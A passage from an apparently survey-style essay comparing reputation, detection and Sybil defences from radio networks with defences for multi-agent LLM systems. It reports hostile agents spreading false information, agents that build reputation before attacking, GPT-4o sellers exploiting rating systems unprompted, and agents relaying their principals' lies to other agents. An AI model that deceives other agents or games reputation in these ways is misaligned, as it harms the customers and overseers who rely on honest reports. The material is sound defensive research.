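The pathrater sends traffic around a suspect, but G-Safeguard stops the suspect from sending anything. In one test by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star-shaped network answered common-sense questions while attackers spread false information. The share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 25% to 74% after three rounds without the detector, but only to 29% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger ones, reducing the share from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

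Results were worse with the G-Safeguard detector in all four network structures when the attack came through manipulated tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chain, for example, the share rose from 21% to 29%. The detector also acts only after an attacker has compromised some agents, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, retested G-Safeguard with less obvious attacks, such as false information in the format and style of an ordinary question. They also tested it with agents that acted whenever a task arrived, as in many real systems, rather than in rounds. The table shows the range of F1 scores across five sets of tests. The F1 score combines the share of compromised agents that a detector finds with the share of the agents it flags that are in fact compromised, and 1 is perfect. BlindGuard is a similar detector that needs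 no examples of attacks, and AcMAS is Xu and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | F1, in rounds | F1, without rounds | Honest agents accused, in rounds | Honest agents accused, without rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 4–6% | 5–7% |

Without rounds, G-Safeguard accused almost half of the honest agents. Its results also varied greatly from one run to the next.

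AcMAS checks a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, instead of reading its messages. It compares them with the average from normal work and flags the agent if they differ too much. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company can use it on its own open-weight models but not on a stranger's agent or one that runs on a closed commercial model. Xu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who slowly shifts what counts as normal.

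Another difficulty is that operators also want to find ordinary mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that researchers had tested detectors such as G-Safeguard on planted or colluding attackers, but not on non-malicious causes of failure such as outdated information. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on the natural errors of agents solving escape-room puzzles. About 20% of the 17,180 actions were wrong. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random wrong action as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

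LLMs given no examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60. The best detector trained only on normal behaviour reached 0.70. With a full set of labelled errors, G-Safeguard reached 0.83, but XGBoost, a standard method that doesn't use the graph of messages, reached 0.88. In these tests, labelled examples mattered more than knowing who had written to whom, but an operator facing a new kind of attack won't have such examples. The detectors were slightly worse at finding the first error in a chain, which an operator most needs to find, than similar errors that occurred alone.

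False accusations do more harm among agents than they did in Marti and colleagues' simulations, because a radio network can usually find another relay, but a team may have only one agent that can do a particular job. Xu and colleagues measured the effect with five specialised agents that answered questions by finding and combining documents. They counted a task as finished if the team produced an answer, right or wrong. When G-Safeguard isolated suspects, the share of tasks finished fell from 96% to 68%. When AcMAS instead pushed a suspect's activations back towards normal and let it continue, the share stayed at 96%.

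## Can reputation steer traffic around bad nodes?

A watchdog can judge only the neighbours its own node uses. A reputation system scores each node from many observations, often including reports from other nodes, so a node can avoid a bad relay before losing any packets to it. The pathrater was a simple system of this kind, but it had little defence against false reports and did not punish selfish nodes.

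### CONFIDANT

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2002), in *Nodes Bearing Grudges*, wanted to put selfish nodes at a disadvantage. They took their idea from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which describes birds that need others to pick parasites off their heads. "Suckers" groom every bird and "cheats" groom none. "Grudgers" groom any bird at first, but stop grooming those that don't return the favour. In simulations that start with mostly cheats, the grudgers eventually take over.

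In the CONFIDANT protocol, nodes refuse to carry traffic for nodes that misbehave. They also learn about misbehavior from what they overhear and from warnings, so a node can avoid a bad one without first being cheated by it. Each node runs four components on top of the DSR routing protocol.

1. The monitor listens to the next node on a route, as a watchdog does.
2. The reputation table lowers a node's rating once its failures pass a threshold. A node's own experience counts most, what it overhears counts less, and reports count according to how far it trusts their source.
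3. The path manager deletes routes that contain a badly rated node and ignores that node's own route requests.
4. The trust manager sends alarms to other nodes and evaluates incoming ones. An alarm from one fully trusted "friend" is enough to act on. Otherwise, several partly trusted nodes must report the same thing.

In *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (2002), Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated 50 moving nodes, 15 of them malicious, on a field one kilometre square. The malicious nodes dropped about 70% of packets when the others had no defence, and less than 3% when the others ran CONFIDANT. Alarms made up less than 3% of control messages. Delivery worsened only slightly even when 60% of the nodes were malicious.

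This was close to a best case. Every honest node counted as a friend of the sender, and the malicious nodes dropped packets but never sent false alarms. In a real network, users would have to set up the friend lists in advance.

### Eight forwards and two drops

The later version of CONFIDANT replaces those lists with a calculation. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, assume that each node has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well. Before A has observed B, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). After B has forwarded g packets and dropped b, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + g, 1 + b), and A's best estimate is

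(1 + g) / (2 + g + b).

Buchegger and Le Boudec estimate the probability of misbehaviour, which is one minus this value.

Suppose A has seen B forward eight packets and drop two. B's score is 9/12, or 0.75. M then falsely reports that it saw B drop 50 packets and forward none. If A counted these reported drops like its own observations, B's score would fall to 9/62, or about 0.15, and A would stop using B.

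A deviation test prevents this. Taken alone, M's report implies a score of 1/52, or about 0.02, which is 0.73 below A's. If A rejects reports that differ from its own score by 0.5 or more, it discards M's report.

Reports that pass the test count for less than A's own observations. In *Self-Policing Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks by Reputation Systems*, Buchegger and Le Boudec gave such reports a weight of one tenth. At that weight, M's report would have lowered B's score only to 0.53 even without the test.

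A also keeps a trust score for each node as a witness, based on how often its reports pass the test. If M earns enough trust, A accepts its reports even when they deviate. The two scores have to be separate because a node can forward every packet and still lie about others. Nodes publish only their own observations, never their scores, so a rumour can't return to a node as new evidence. Under this rule, most of the agents that joined in the planted accusation on Microsoft's platform would have had nothing to publish.

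Buchegger and Le Boudec tested the method with 100 nodes, of which 30 misbehaved and 30 lied. When nodes discarded deviating reports, they found the misbehaving nodes almost as fast as when all reports were honest. Mundinger and Le Boudec, in *Analysis of a reputation system for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with liars*, showed mathematically that liars have no effect until their number passes a threshold. If reports have weight w, the threshold is roughly 1/(1 + w) of all reports, or 91% when w is 0.1.

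That seems too reassuring for nodes that have just met. If A has never observed B, its score for B is 0.5, and every report must differ from that by less than 0.5. M's lie about the 50 dropped packets would therefore pass the test and, even at one tenth of the weight, lower B's score to 0.15. A would then reject honest reports that B forwards nearly everything, because they would deviate too much from its new score. Buchegger and Le Boudec call this effect brainwashing and describe it for a node surrounded by colluding liars, but under their formula one early liar is enough to cause it.

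Smaller lies can pass the test even when A knows B. M could lower B's score from 0.75 to 0.60 by reporting 13 forwards and 37 drops, and then to 0.49 by reporting 5 forwards and 45 drops. Buchegger and Le Boudec expect such lies to have very little impact. That is true if A has hundreds of observations of its own, or if the threshold is much stricter than 0.5. But a strict threshold also excludes honest reports, since the first node to notice that B has gone bad will disagree with everyone else. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore don't punish nodes for deviating reports, and only reduce their influence.

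### OCEAN and first-hand evidence

Bansal and Baker, in *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks*, asked how well nodes would do if they ignored reports from other nodes. In their system, OCEAN, each node rates only its direct neighbours. A neighbour starts at 0, gains 1 for each packet it forwards and loses 2 for each packet it drops. If its rating falls below −40, the node puts it on a list of faulty neighbours and rejects all its traffic. A neighbour that drops every packet is therefore listed after about 20 packets, while one that drops fewer than one in three should never be listed.

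A node also adds its faulty list to the route requests it forwards, so that others don't build a route for that request through the listed nodes. After a period without contact, the node takes a faulty neighbour off the list. It doesn't reset the neighbour's rating to 0, so the neighbour soon goes back on the list if it misbehaves again.

OCEAN kept 90% of normal throughput when 25% of the nodes misbehaved. Bansal and Baker then compared it with an otherwise identical system in which nodes also broadcast alarms, and every node that heard an alarm added the accused node to its own list. In this comparison, 10 of the 40 nodes dropped packets they had agreed to carry.

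| Condition | Better system |
|---|---|
| Nodes move a lot, and many drops are needed for a "faulty" verdict | Alarms |
| Few drops are needed for a "faulty" verdict | OCEAN |
| Each system uses its own best threshold | OCEAN can do better, even with fast movement |

Alarms help when nodes often meet new neighbours, because each node already has some information about the neighbours it meets. But if nodes judge each other quickly, they make more mistakes, and alarms spread those mistakes.

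The comparison is weaker than it looks. Bansal and Baker averaged 20 runs per setting, and when nodes moved a lot, the standard deviation was about 1.35 times the average. That makes the average uncertain by about 30%, so small differences could be due to chance. Their alarm system also treated every accusation as true, unlike the Bayesian CONFIDANT, and no node sent false alarms on purpose. The simulations show that a network can work reasonably well without reports, but they don't show that reports add nothing when nodes check them.

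OCEAN is also lenient toward misbehaving nodes. They kept good throughput for their own traffic, partly because they used OCEAN themselves to avoid one another. Alarms punished these nodes more by warning others about them in advance.

### Paying selfish nodes

Another remedy for selfishness is to pay nodes for forwarding. Buttyán and Hubaux proposed a virtual currency called nuglets. Senders pay nodes for each hop, and a node that wants to send its own packets has to earn nuglets first. A tamper-proof module in each device holds the balance so its owner can't increase it. Sprite, which Zhong, Chen and Yang proposed in 2003, needs no special hardware. Nodes keep receipts for the messages they handle and later submit the receipts to a central service, which charges the senders and credits the relays.

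Bansal and Baker tried a version without either. Each node keeps a balance for every neighbour, which rises when the neighbour accepts a packet to forward and falls when the neighbour sends one to be forwarded. But nodes at the edge of a network get few packets to forward and soon run out of credit. Giving every node a little free credit over time helps them, but it also helps selfish nodes. When free credit was scarce, the throughput of selfish nodes fell to between a fifth and a sixth, but that of cooperative nodes also fell by half.

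Payment doesn't stop malicious nodes, which are willing to bear the cost. It may suit agents better than radios in one respect, because many agents already charge for their work and don't need a new currency. The harder part is paying only for good work.

### Attacks on the scores

Reputation systems from the early 2000s differ mainly in which reports they let a node use. Besides CONFIDANT and OCEAN, Buchegger and Le Boudec reviewed CORE (Michiardi and Molva), SORI (He, Wu and Khosla) and Context-Aware Detection (Paul and Westhoff).

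| System | Reports that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian CONFIDANT | Praise and accusations close to the node's own score | Early lies about strangers |
| CORE | Praise only | Colluders can praise one another |
| SORI | All, weighted by how well the witness forwards packets | Liars that forward well |
| Context-Aware Detection | Accusations from at least four nodes | A lone honest witness counts as misbehaving |
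| OCEAN | None, apart from the lists in route requests | Every node learns from its own losses |

CORE's rule prevents both false accusations and true warnings. CORE keeps separate scores for a node's own observations, other nodes' reports and performance of particular functions, and combines them into one value between −1 and 1. An isolated node cannot show that it has started to behave well, so it stays isolated.

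**False praise** is easy to produce when praise is free, because an attacker can have its own nodes recommend one another and create false identities to supply as many votes as it likes. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments as evidence instead, so false praise costs money. Its dataset contains 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. The system rates a seller separately for each buyer, according to the chains of payments that connect the seller to others the buyer already trusts. Even a thousand invented customers don't help a seller unless someone the buyer trusts has dealt with them.

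In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the attacker 20% of the buyers' total spending. It was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends sellers to buyers with similar histories. The same protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they also lack connections to the trusted group. Payment is also an imperfect sign of quality, since a customer may pay before finding out that the work is bad.

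**Alternating good and bad conduct** exploits the fact that a reputation score counts past behavior. If B forwarded 1,000 packets and then began to drop everything, its score under the simple Beta calculation would not fall to 0.5 until it had dropped 1,000.

CONFIDANT therefore discounts old evidence. Before adding each new observation, A multiplies both counts by a factor u, which is 0.99 in the simulations, so the score depends on roughly the last 100 observations. B's score now reaches 0.5 after 69 drops. With u at 0.9, it would take only seven, but a short run of radio collisions could then get an honest node classified as misbehaving.

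Fading does not catch a node that cheats at a steady, low rate. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing (2025)*, a survey, describes attackers that repeat a fixed cycle of good and bad actions. If B cycled through three good actions and one bad one, its score would stay near 0.75. CONFIDANT is less tolerant of nodes it has caught before, but A would catch B the first time only if A's standards were strict enough to exclude many honest nodes.

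Fading is also meant to let isolated nodes return, so A keeps shrinking both counts when it has no contact with B. But under the published formula, this doesn't change B's score, because the ratio between the counts stays the same. It only gives the next piece of evidence more weight.

A node can erase a bad record by **returning under a new name**. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that an identity must last longer than the time needed to detect misbehaviour. In a moving network of 100 nodes, it took on the order of 100 packets for every node to identify all the nodes that refused to forward. Bansal and Baker suggest that newcomers should have to prove they have recently done some computing work before anyone accepts them, which would slow down both attackers and honest nodes with weak processors.

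For agents that earn money, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat the choice as an investment decision. An agent can protect its reputation and keep earning, or cheat once, take what customers have entrusted to it and start again. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if

lost future income + cost of starting again + lost deposit > gain from cheating.

Suppose an agent with a good reputation earns $100 a week more than a newcomer, and if it started over under a new identity, it would close this gap steadily over ten weeks. Cheating would cost the agent about $500 in lost income, plus perhaps $20 to set up the new identity, so it would gain by stealing $1,000. A deposit of $600, which it forfeits if it cheats, would make the theft unprofitable.

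A better reputation raises both sides of this inequality, because customers entrust more to an agent with a good record. Deposits also tie up honest agents' money, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this can affect how hard those agents work.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Each seller chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. When ratings were the only control, sellers began to exploit weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. Deception fell when sellers could attach a deposit to a claim and buyers could challenge the claim for a fixed fee. If a challenged seller had lied, the seller lost the deposit, which could turn a profit into a loss.

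This remedy works only if someone can verify the claim after the sale. In the simulation, a product was either high or low quality, and the check was always right. Few customers could settle a dispute over a legal opinion or a travel plan so easily.

**Rare meetings** make all these attacks easier. A connection in Bansal and Baker's simulations lasted eight packets, so a node might lose two complete connections and part of a third before it gave up on a bad neighbour. Reports from other nodes would help it identify bad neighbours sooner, but they would also bring back the problem of nodes that lie.

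Agents will often have even less evidence. Nodes in those simulations sent four packets a second, so the 69 drops in the fading example would take about 17 seconds. An agent that does ten jobs a day could cheat for a week before its score fell as far, and each failure might do much more harm than a lost packet.

### Credibility scores for AI agents

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested whether a team can learn which of its members to believe. The main experiments used five agents running on small open models, and three of the agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors.

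1. Each agent starts with the same score, for example 0.5.
2. The agents answer a question, exchange messages and revise their answers.
3. A coordinator combines the answers and gives more weight to agents with high scores.
4. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, gives the final answer a reward, r, between −1 and 1. It also estimates how much each agent contributed, c.
5. The system multiplies each agent's score by 1 + ηcr, where η is a number that sets the speed of learning.

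If η were 0.5, an agent responsible for 40% of a completely wrong answer would lose 20% of its score. So an honest, persuasive agent that made one mistake would lose more than a hostile agent that nobody listened to.

On school mathematics questions, teams of Qwen2.5 agents answered 75.5% correctly with the scores and 65% without them. On a harder set of mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed around 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile. Without them, accuracy varied widely and never exceeded 24%.

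The benefit varied. Accuracy on research questions rose by 51 percentage points in one arrangement of Llama 3.2 agents but fell by 7 points in one arrangement of Mistral agents. On the school mathematics questions, a simple majority vote beat the scores even though most of the agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that honest agents sometimes talked the hostile ones into giving the right answer, which suggests that the hostile agents were fairly weak adversaries.

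Results also depended heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 teams' accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a team needs a much stronger judge, it may be simpler to have the judge answer the question.

Those hostile agents misbehaved from the first question, so their past behaviour was a good predictor of what they would do next. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes agents that earn a good reputation before they attack. In one example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, and three hostile agents agree on a wrong one. If votes are weighted by reputation, the three win when each has more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of an honest agent.

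MiniRep therefore examines each answer before it applies the agent's record. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a second detector looks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions. The system also measures how much other agents agree, but limits the influence of agents that run on the same model, because their agreement is weak evidence. It then adjusts the agents' weights and combines the answers of seven of the ten.

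Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods on 100 tasks of each type. Three of the ten agents were hostile. The table shows average scores in per cent, and the best other method may differ from row to row.

| Task | Best other method | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no attack | 59.25 | 66.75 |
| Mathematics, under attack | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming, no attack | 79.50 | 77.75 |
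| Programming, under attack | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Recognising emotions (F1), no attack | 36.42 | 34.42 |
| Recognising emotions (F1), under attack | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep led in mathematics by about 7.5 points both with and without an attack, so most of that lead seems to come from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attackers. Among the other methods, a Beta score much like CONFIDANT's did best under attack.

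Zhang and colleagues give separate results on programming tasks for agents that turned hostile after earning a reputation. MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight cases, by one to three points, tied in two and lost in one. But the attacks hardly reduced programming scores for any of the leading methods, so this was not a severe test of betrayal. The agents in all these comparisons also answered independently, so a trusted agent had no chance to mislead the others in discussion.

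### When the agent behind the name changes

A Beta score rests on the assumption that a node behaves much the same over the period the score covers. Buchegger and Le Boudec recommend choosing the fading factor to match the number of observations over which that assumption is reasonable. A radio relay runs the same software for months, but an agent's operator can replace its model or rewrite its prompt overnight, and the agent's memory changes with every job. The agent keeps its name, keys and score through all these changes, and also after picking up hostile instructions from a message.

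None of the scoring experiments changed an agent's model, prompt or memory halfway through. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In its experiments, agents that were all honest scheduled meetings for a professor and several teaching assistants. In one set of runs, the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.4. The agents for the professor and seven assistants agreed on a time in none of ten runs when each agent handled its conversations separately, and in nine of ten when each could see all its conversations together.

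Only the handling of memory had changed between the two arrangements, not the models or the task. A reputation score from the first would have been useless for predicting results in the second. The change was in competence rather than honesty, but either kind of change can harm a customer who needs a meeting booked.

An agent's honesty may also depend on its principal. In another experiment, agents refused direct requests to lie but passed on false information that their principals had given them as fact. One agent would falsely tell another that a prior commitment had been cancelled, and the second agent would often book over it. The deception worked in every run with GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The agent that passed on the lie could have had a clean record, earned while working for a different principal or before its principal had a reason to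 lie.

An operator could attach scores to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and reset them when any part changed. Honest agents would then lose their records with each update, and a dishonest operator could erase a bad record by changing one word of the prompt. Keeping the principal's record as well would prevent this, if somebody had verified the principal's identity. Outsiders would still have to trust the operator's statement about what is running. It seems safer to use reputation to decide which agents to try, and to check important work whatever the score.

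### Honest specialists who disagree

Two honest neighbours with enough observations should arrive at similar scores for the same relay, because a packet either went out or didn't, but two honest customers of the same agent may score it very differently. A law firm might find that a writing agent fails on four jobs out of five, while a travel company is happy with nine out of ten. Their scores of roughly 0.2 and 0.9 differ by more than 0.5, so under the deviation test each firm would discard the other's report and trust the other firm less as a witness.

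Judging an agent by the group's result causes a similar problem. In Chugh and colleagues' tests with individual meetings, the professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order requests arrived and would not move earlier bookings to fit in later students. A student's agent could therefore fail because it asked last, and a score based on outcomes would penalize it for that.

Agreement among agents is weak evidence of a good answer when the question has no single clear answer. MiniRep used agreement as part of its evidence, and when nobody attacked, its F1 score on recognising emotions, where honest readers often differ, was lower than that of a plain majority vote. A specialist who correctly disagrees with the majority would also score low on agreement, although MiniRep's separate check of the answer's content might help.

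Separate scores for different kinds of work, as in CORE, let the law firm and the travel company both be right, but each score then rests on fewer ratings. If an agent has 100 good ratings in one field, replacing one with a bad rating lowers its Beta score from 0.99 to 0.98. If the same 100 ratings are spread evenly over 20 fields, each field has only five, and replacing one with a bad rating lowers that field's score from 0.86 to 0.71.

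## Can one attacker be stopped from posing as many participants?

Majority votes, reputation reports and backup routes help against hostile nodes only if different names belong to different participants. In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many names, so a node that asks five others may be asking the attacker five times. The false auditors on Microsoft's platform, who confirmed one another's story, used this method. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker can make a valid key for every name.

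*The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) describes what an attacker can do with extra names in a radio network. Several routes that seem to have no relay in common may all run through one device. The attacker can outvote honest nodes or accuse them of misbehaving. It can also spread its own misbehaviour over many names so that none of them reaches a watchdog's threshold.

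### Why tests and vouching fail

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a node can tell that two strangers are different participants. His model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time and that no attacker can break the encryption. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better in a real network.

In Douceur's model, nodes know one another only through messages. A node can therefore learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, its own tests or other nodes' reports. Douceur leaves out the authority and examines the other two sources.

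To prove to A that they are separate, two participants must do something that one could not do alone. A might send each identity a different random number, y, and ask for two values, x and z, such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in a given number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but A can check an answer with a single hash. A could also ask each identity to store a large amount of random data, or to answer a broadcast within a short time.

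A verifier that tests participants' resources has to make the test easy enough for the weakest honest device to pass. An attacker with ρ times that device's resources can pass under ρ identities. If the weakest device is an old phone, a server 50 times as powerful can pass under 50 identities.

This limit applies only if A tests all identities at the same moment. If the puzzle takes an hour, an attacker with one weak device can solve it under a new name every hour and have 24 identities after a day, with no upper limit given enough time. Storage tests are a partial exception, because A can keep asking for random excerpts of the data, so the attacker can't delete one identity's data to make room for the next. But the test must fill most of a device's storage to be useful, which leaves little room for other work.

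Directly testing every identity in a large network at the same time is impractical, so a participant might also accept any stranger vouched for by some number q of identities it has already accepted. An attacker who holds q accepted identities can then vouch for any number of others. The attacker can obtain those q identities with fewer than q devices. If q is five, two computers with the combined resources of seven minimal devices can pass the direct test under five names.

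Vouching can also be fooled when nodes test newcomers at different times. Suppose 100 honest nodes each run their tests at different hours, and A accepts anyone with five vouchers. An attacker with one weak device can pass the tests of five nodes under one name, then the tests of five others under a second name, and so on until it has 20 identities, each with five honest vouchers. A system that tolerates up to a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile participant in 60.

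Douceur concludes that tests and vouching are reliable only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everybody tests all identities at the same time, and a participant accepts a vouched-for identity only when more identities vouch for it than there are hostile participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Somebody therefore has to certify that each identity belongs to a different participant.

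A system may depend on such an authority without its designers noticing. Some file-sharing systems of the time derived a node's identity from its Internet address, and so relied on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature, which would let users vary their addresses, could accidentally remove this protection.

The argument leaves open how the authority should do its job. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority in practice has to check manually or in person that no one has two certificates, which can be expensive and slow. It must also discover and revoke stolen identities.

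### Radios, positions and keys

Radio neighbours know slightly more about each other than the nodes in Douceur's model, because every transmission comes from a physical device. Newsome and colleagues tried to use this in networks of cheap sensors by testing the radio. They rejected puzzles and storage tests because an attacker could easily bring a computer thousands of times more powerful than a sensor.

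1. A assigns each of its n neighbours a different channel.
2. All neighbours transmit at the same moment.
3. A listens to one channel, which it picks at random.
4. If A hears nothing, the name assigned to that channel is false.

The test assumes that each device has one radio, which can use only one channel at a time. An attacker's device can then transmit for one of its names but not for the others. If s of the n names are false, A misses all of them in r rounds with probability

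((n − s)/n)^r.

If one of A's 15 neighbours is false, A has a 25% chance of missing it after 20 rounds and a 3% chance after 50. If three are false, the chance after 20 rounds falls to about 1%.

The test is much weaker when A has fewer channels than neighbours, because A can then test only some of the names at once. Suppose five hostile devices use ten names. If A has five channels or fewer, a hostile device is always free to transmit for each false name under test, and A never detects anything. An attacker can also buy a radio that uses several channels at once, a problem Newsome and colleagues already expected from software-controlled radios. A can test only direct neighbours, so the attacker can also pretend that its false nodes are further away and that it relays their messages.

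Another defence, suited to sensors that never move, is to check positions, since all the names of one device are in the same place. However, no one had a secure way to determine a node's exact position, so the network could at best confirm that a node was within some region and limit the number of nodes there. An attacker that moves could pass the check in one region under one name and then in another region under a second name, unless the network checked both regions at once. Douceur found the same weakness in puzzles.

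Newsome and colleagues had the most confidence in secret keys that the network's owner loads onto the sensors before deployment. In one version, each sensor gets 200 keys from a pool of 20,000, and a one-way function of its name determines which ones. An attacker that invents a name won't have most of the 200 keys assigned to that name, and other nodes can ask it to prove it has any of those keys that they also hold. But the attacker can collect keys by capturing sensors, then try names until it finds one whose keys it has.

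If the whole network checks each newcomer, the attacker must capture at least 150 sensors before a random name has even a 1 in 2^64 chance of working. If only 30 nodes check, capturing about 30 sensors is enough to reach the same odds. In a version where pairs of nodes calculate a key that only they share, the attacker must capture about 400 sensors to have a 5% chance of being able to invent names.

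These results are strong, but they depend on the owner who loads the keys, a central authority of the kind Douceur called for. Newsome and colleagues also recommend keeping a list of all the sensors the owner has deployed, which depends on the same authority. Neither method prevents an attacker from capturing a sensor and using its real name.

### Names that travel together

Movement makes position checks harder, but it can also expose an attacker. If one device uses ten names, those names always move together. *Detecting the Sybil Attack in Mobile Ad hoc Networks* (Piro, Shields and Levine, 2007) showed in simulations that a single node can detect this shared movement just by listening to traffic, and that several nodes that trust one another can detect it more accurately.

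This detector can't distinguish a group of rescue workers walking side by side from one attacker using many names. Piro and colleagues therefore added a check for collisions between transmissions. Ten separate radios will sometimes transmit at the same time and interfere, but a single radio can't collide with itself. The method applies only to names that the attacker uses at the same time. It would presumably also fail against an attacker with several devices that swap names among themselves, since no two names would stay together for long.

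### Counting links between people

An attacker can invent a thousand identities in a minute, but needs much longer to persuade a thousand people to trust them. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) bases a defence on this difference, and a successor, SybilLimit, improves on it.

Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* explains the idea with a graph in which each node is an identity and each link means that the two owners trust each other in real life and have exchanged a secret key outside the system. An "attack edge" links an honest user to one of the attacker's identities. Each attack edge requires an honest person's consent, so the attacker can't get more of them by inventing more names. The attacker can create many false identities and link them closely to one another, but only a few links connect them to everybody else.

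To use this, A starts several random walks, each moving from node to node along randomly chosen links. In a well-connected network, a short walk can end almost anywhere. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so walks stay short even with a million users. When a stranger asks to be accepted, A checks whether the stranger's walks meet its own. Most walks that start at honest nodes stay among honest nodes, so they tend to meet. Walks from a false identity can reach the honest nodes only through an attack edge.

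The protocols limit how many false identities A accepts for each attack edge, but they don't catch every one. The table gives this limit for n honest nodes and for a synthetic social network of one million honest nodes.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per attack edge, order of growth | √n · log n | log n |
| The same, with a million honest nodes | About 2,000 | About 10 |
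| Attack edges up to which the limit holds | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

Many voting protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the identities are hostile. With a million honest users, that allows for almost 500,000 false identities. An attacker would reach this number with about 250 attack edges under SybilGuard and about 50,000 under SybilLimit. It would be hard to do much better than SybilLimit by the same method because, as Yu points out, an attacker can always add a few identities per attack edge without noticeably changing the network's structure.

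The protocols also reject some honest users. Yu considers an error rate of 20% acceptable for a system in which users store backups on one another's computers, because a user who rejects honest users loses only some storage space. The same rate would be harder to accept in a marketplace, where the rejected users lose their customers.

A more basic objection is that random walks detect communities rather than dishonesty. A accepts the nodes in its own closely linked group. If honest users form separate groups with few links between them, such as speakers of two languages, A may reject the other group for the same reason it rejects false identities. An attacker can also seek links to A's own friends, which make a false identity look like a member of A's community. And because friendships change, the attacker can replace its rejected identities and try again with other victims.

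### Identities that are only programs

A server can answer on thousands of connections at once, so the radio test has no equivalent for AI agents. Checking positions doesn't help either, because a thousand agents in one data centre may belong to a thousand honest customers of the same cloud company.

The time a message takes to travel is the last remaining evidence of a participant's physical location. *Web3 Sybil avoidance using network latency* (Stokkink, Ileri and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this delay to detect fake identities among strangers on the Internet. Identities on one machine should show similar delays, but so should honest agents in the same data centre. An attacker can also vary the delays by renting servers in different places. Yu et al. estimated that an attacker with a few tens of network positions could defeat an earlier scheme that located users by their delays.

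The simple tests that websites use don't stop a serious attacker. Yu reported in 2011 that people would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish humans from programs, for a few dollars. CAPTCHAs make even less sense in a system where all the legitimate users are programs. A limit of one account per Internet address shuts out honest users who share an address and doesn't stop an attacker who controls a block of addresses. Computational puzzles still have the weaknesses that Douceur described.

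Social links could work for agents if they represented trust between the agents' principals. Links between the agents themselves would be much weaker evidence. The argument for SybilLimit depends on attack edges being hard to create, and many agents on Microsoft's platform cooperated with strangers after a single message. Many useful agents would also have few links of any kind. For example, a traveller's assistant may need to book with a hotel whose owner nobody in the traveller's circle has met.

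Similar behavior is not reliable evidence that one attacker controls a group of agents. In Tor, a network of volunteer relays that hides its users' locations, relays under one attacker's control often go online and offline together and have similar settings. But honest agents can look just as similar, because they may run on the same model, give the same answers in the same style, and restart together when their hosting company installs an update. A detector that treated similarity as proof of a Sybil attack would accuse many innocent agents, and an attacker could avoid it by giving each identity a different model and writing style.

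Similarity is still a good reason to give votes less weight, and MiniRep does this for agents that run on the same model. A collective that counts ten such agents as roughly one vote doesn't have to decide whether they belong to an attacker. This won't stop an attacker with ten different models, but it makes the attack more expensive.

Waiting for false identities to reveal themselves doesn't solve the problem either. Yu et al. note that such identities can behave well at first, then attack and do much more damage than their earlier contributions were worth. An attacker can automate the good behaviour as easily as the registration.

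### A thousand newcomers with little influence each

If a system can't keep false identities out, it can try to make new ones nearly powerless. In *Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson (2026) designed rules to do this for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. Johnson expects most contributions to pass without a vote because nobody objects within a set time. If somebody objects, or the topic is especially sensitive, reviewers vote. An agent's vote counts for more if the agent has a good record and trusted agents have rated it well. Every newcomer's vote has the same minimum weight, w.

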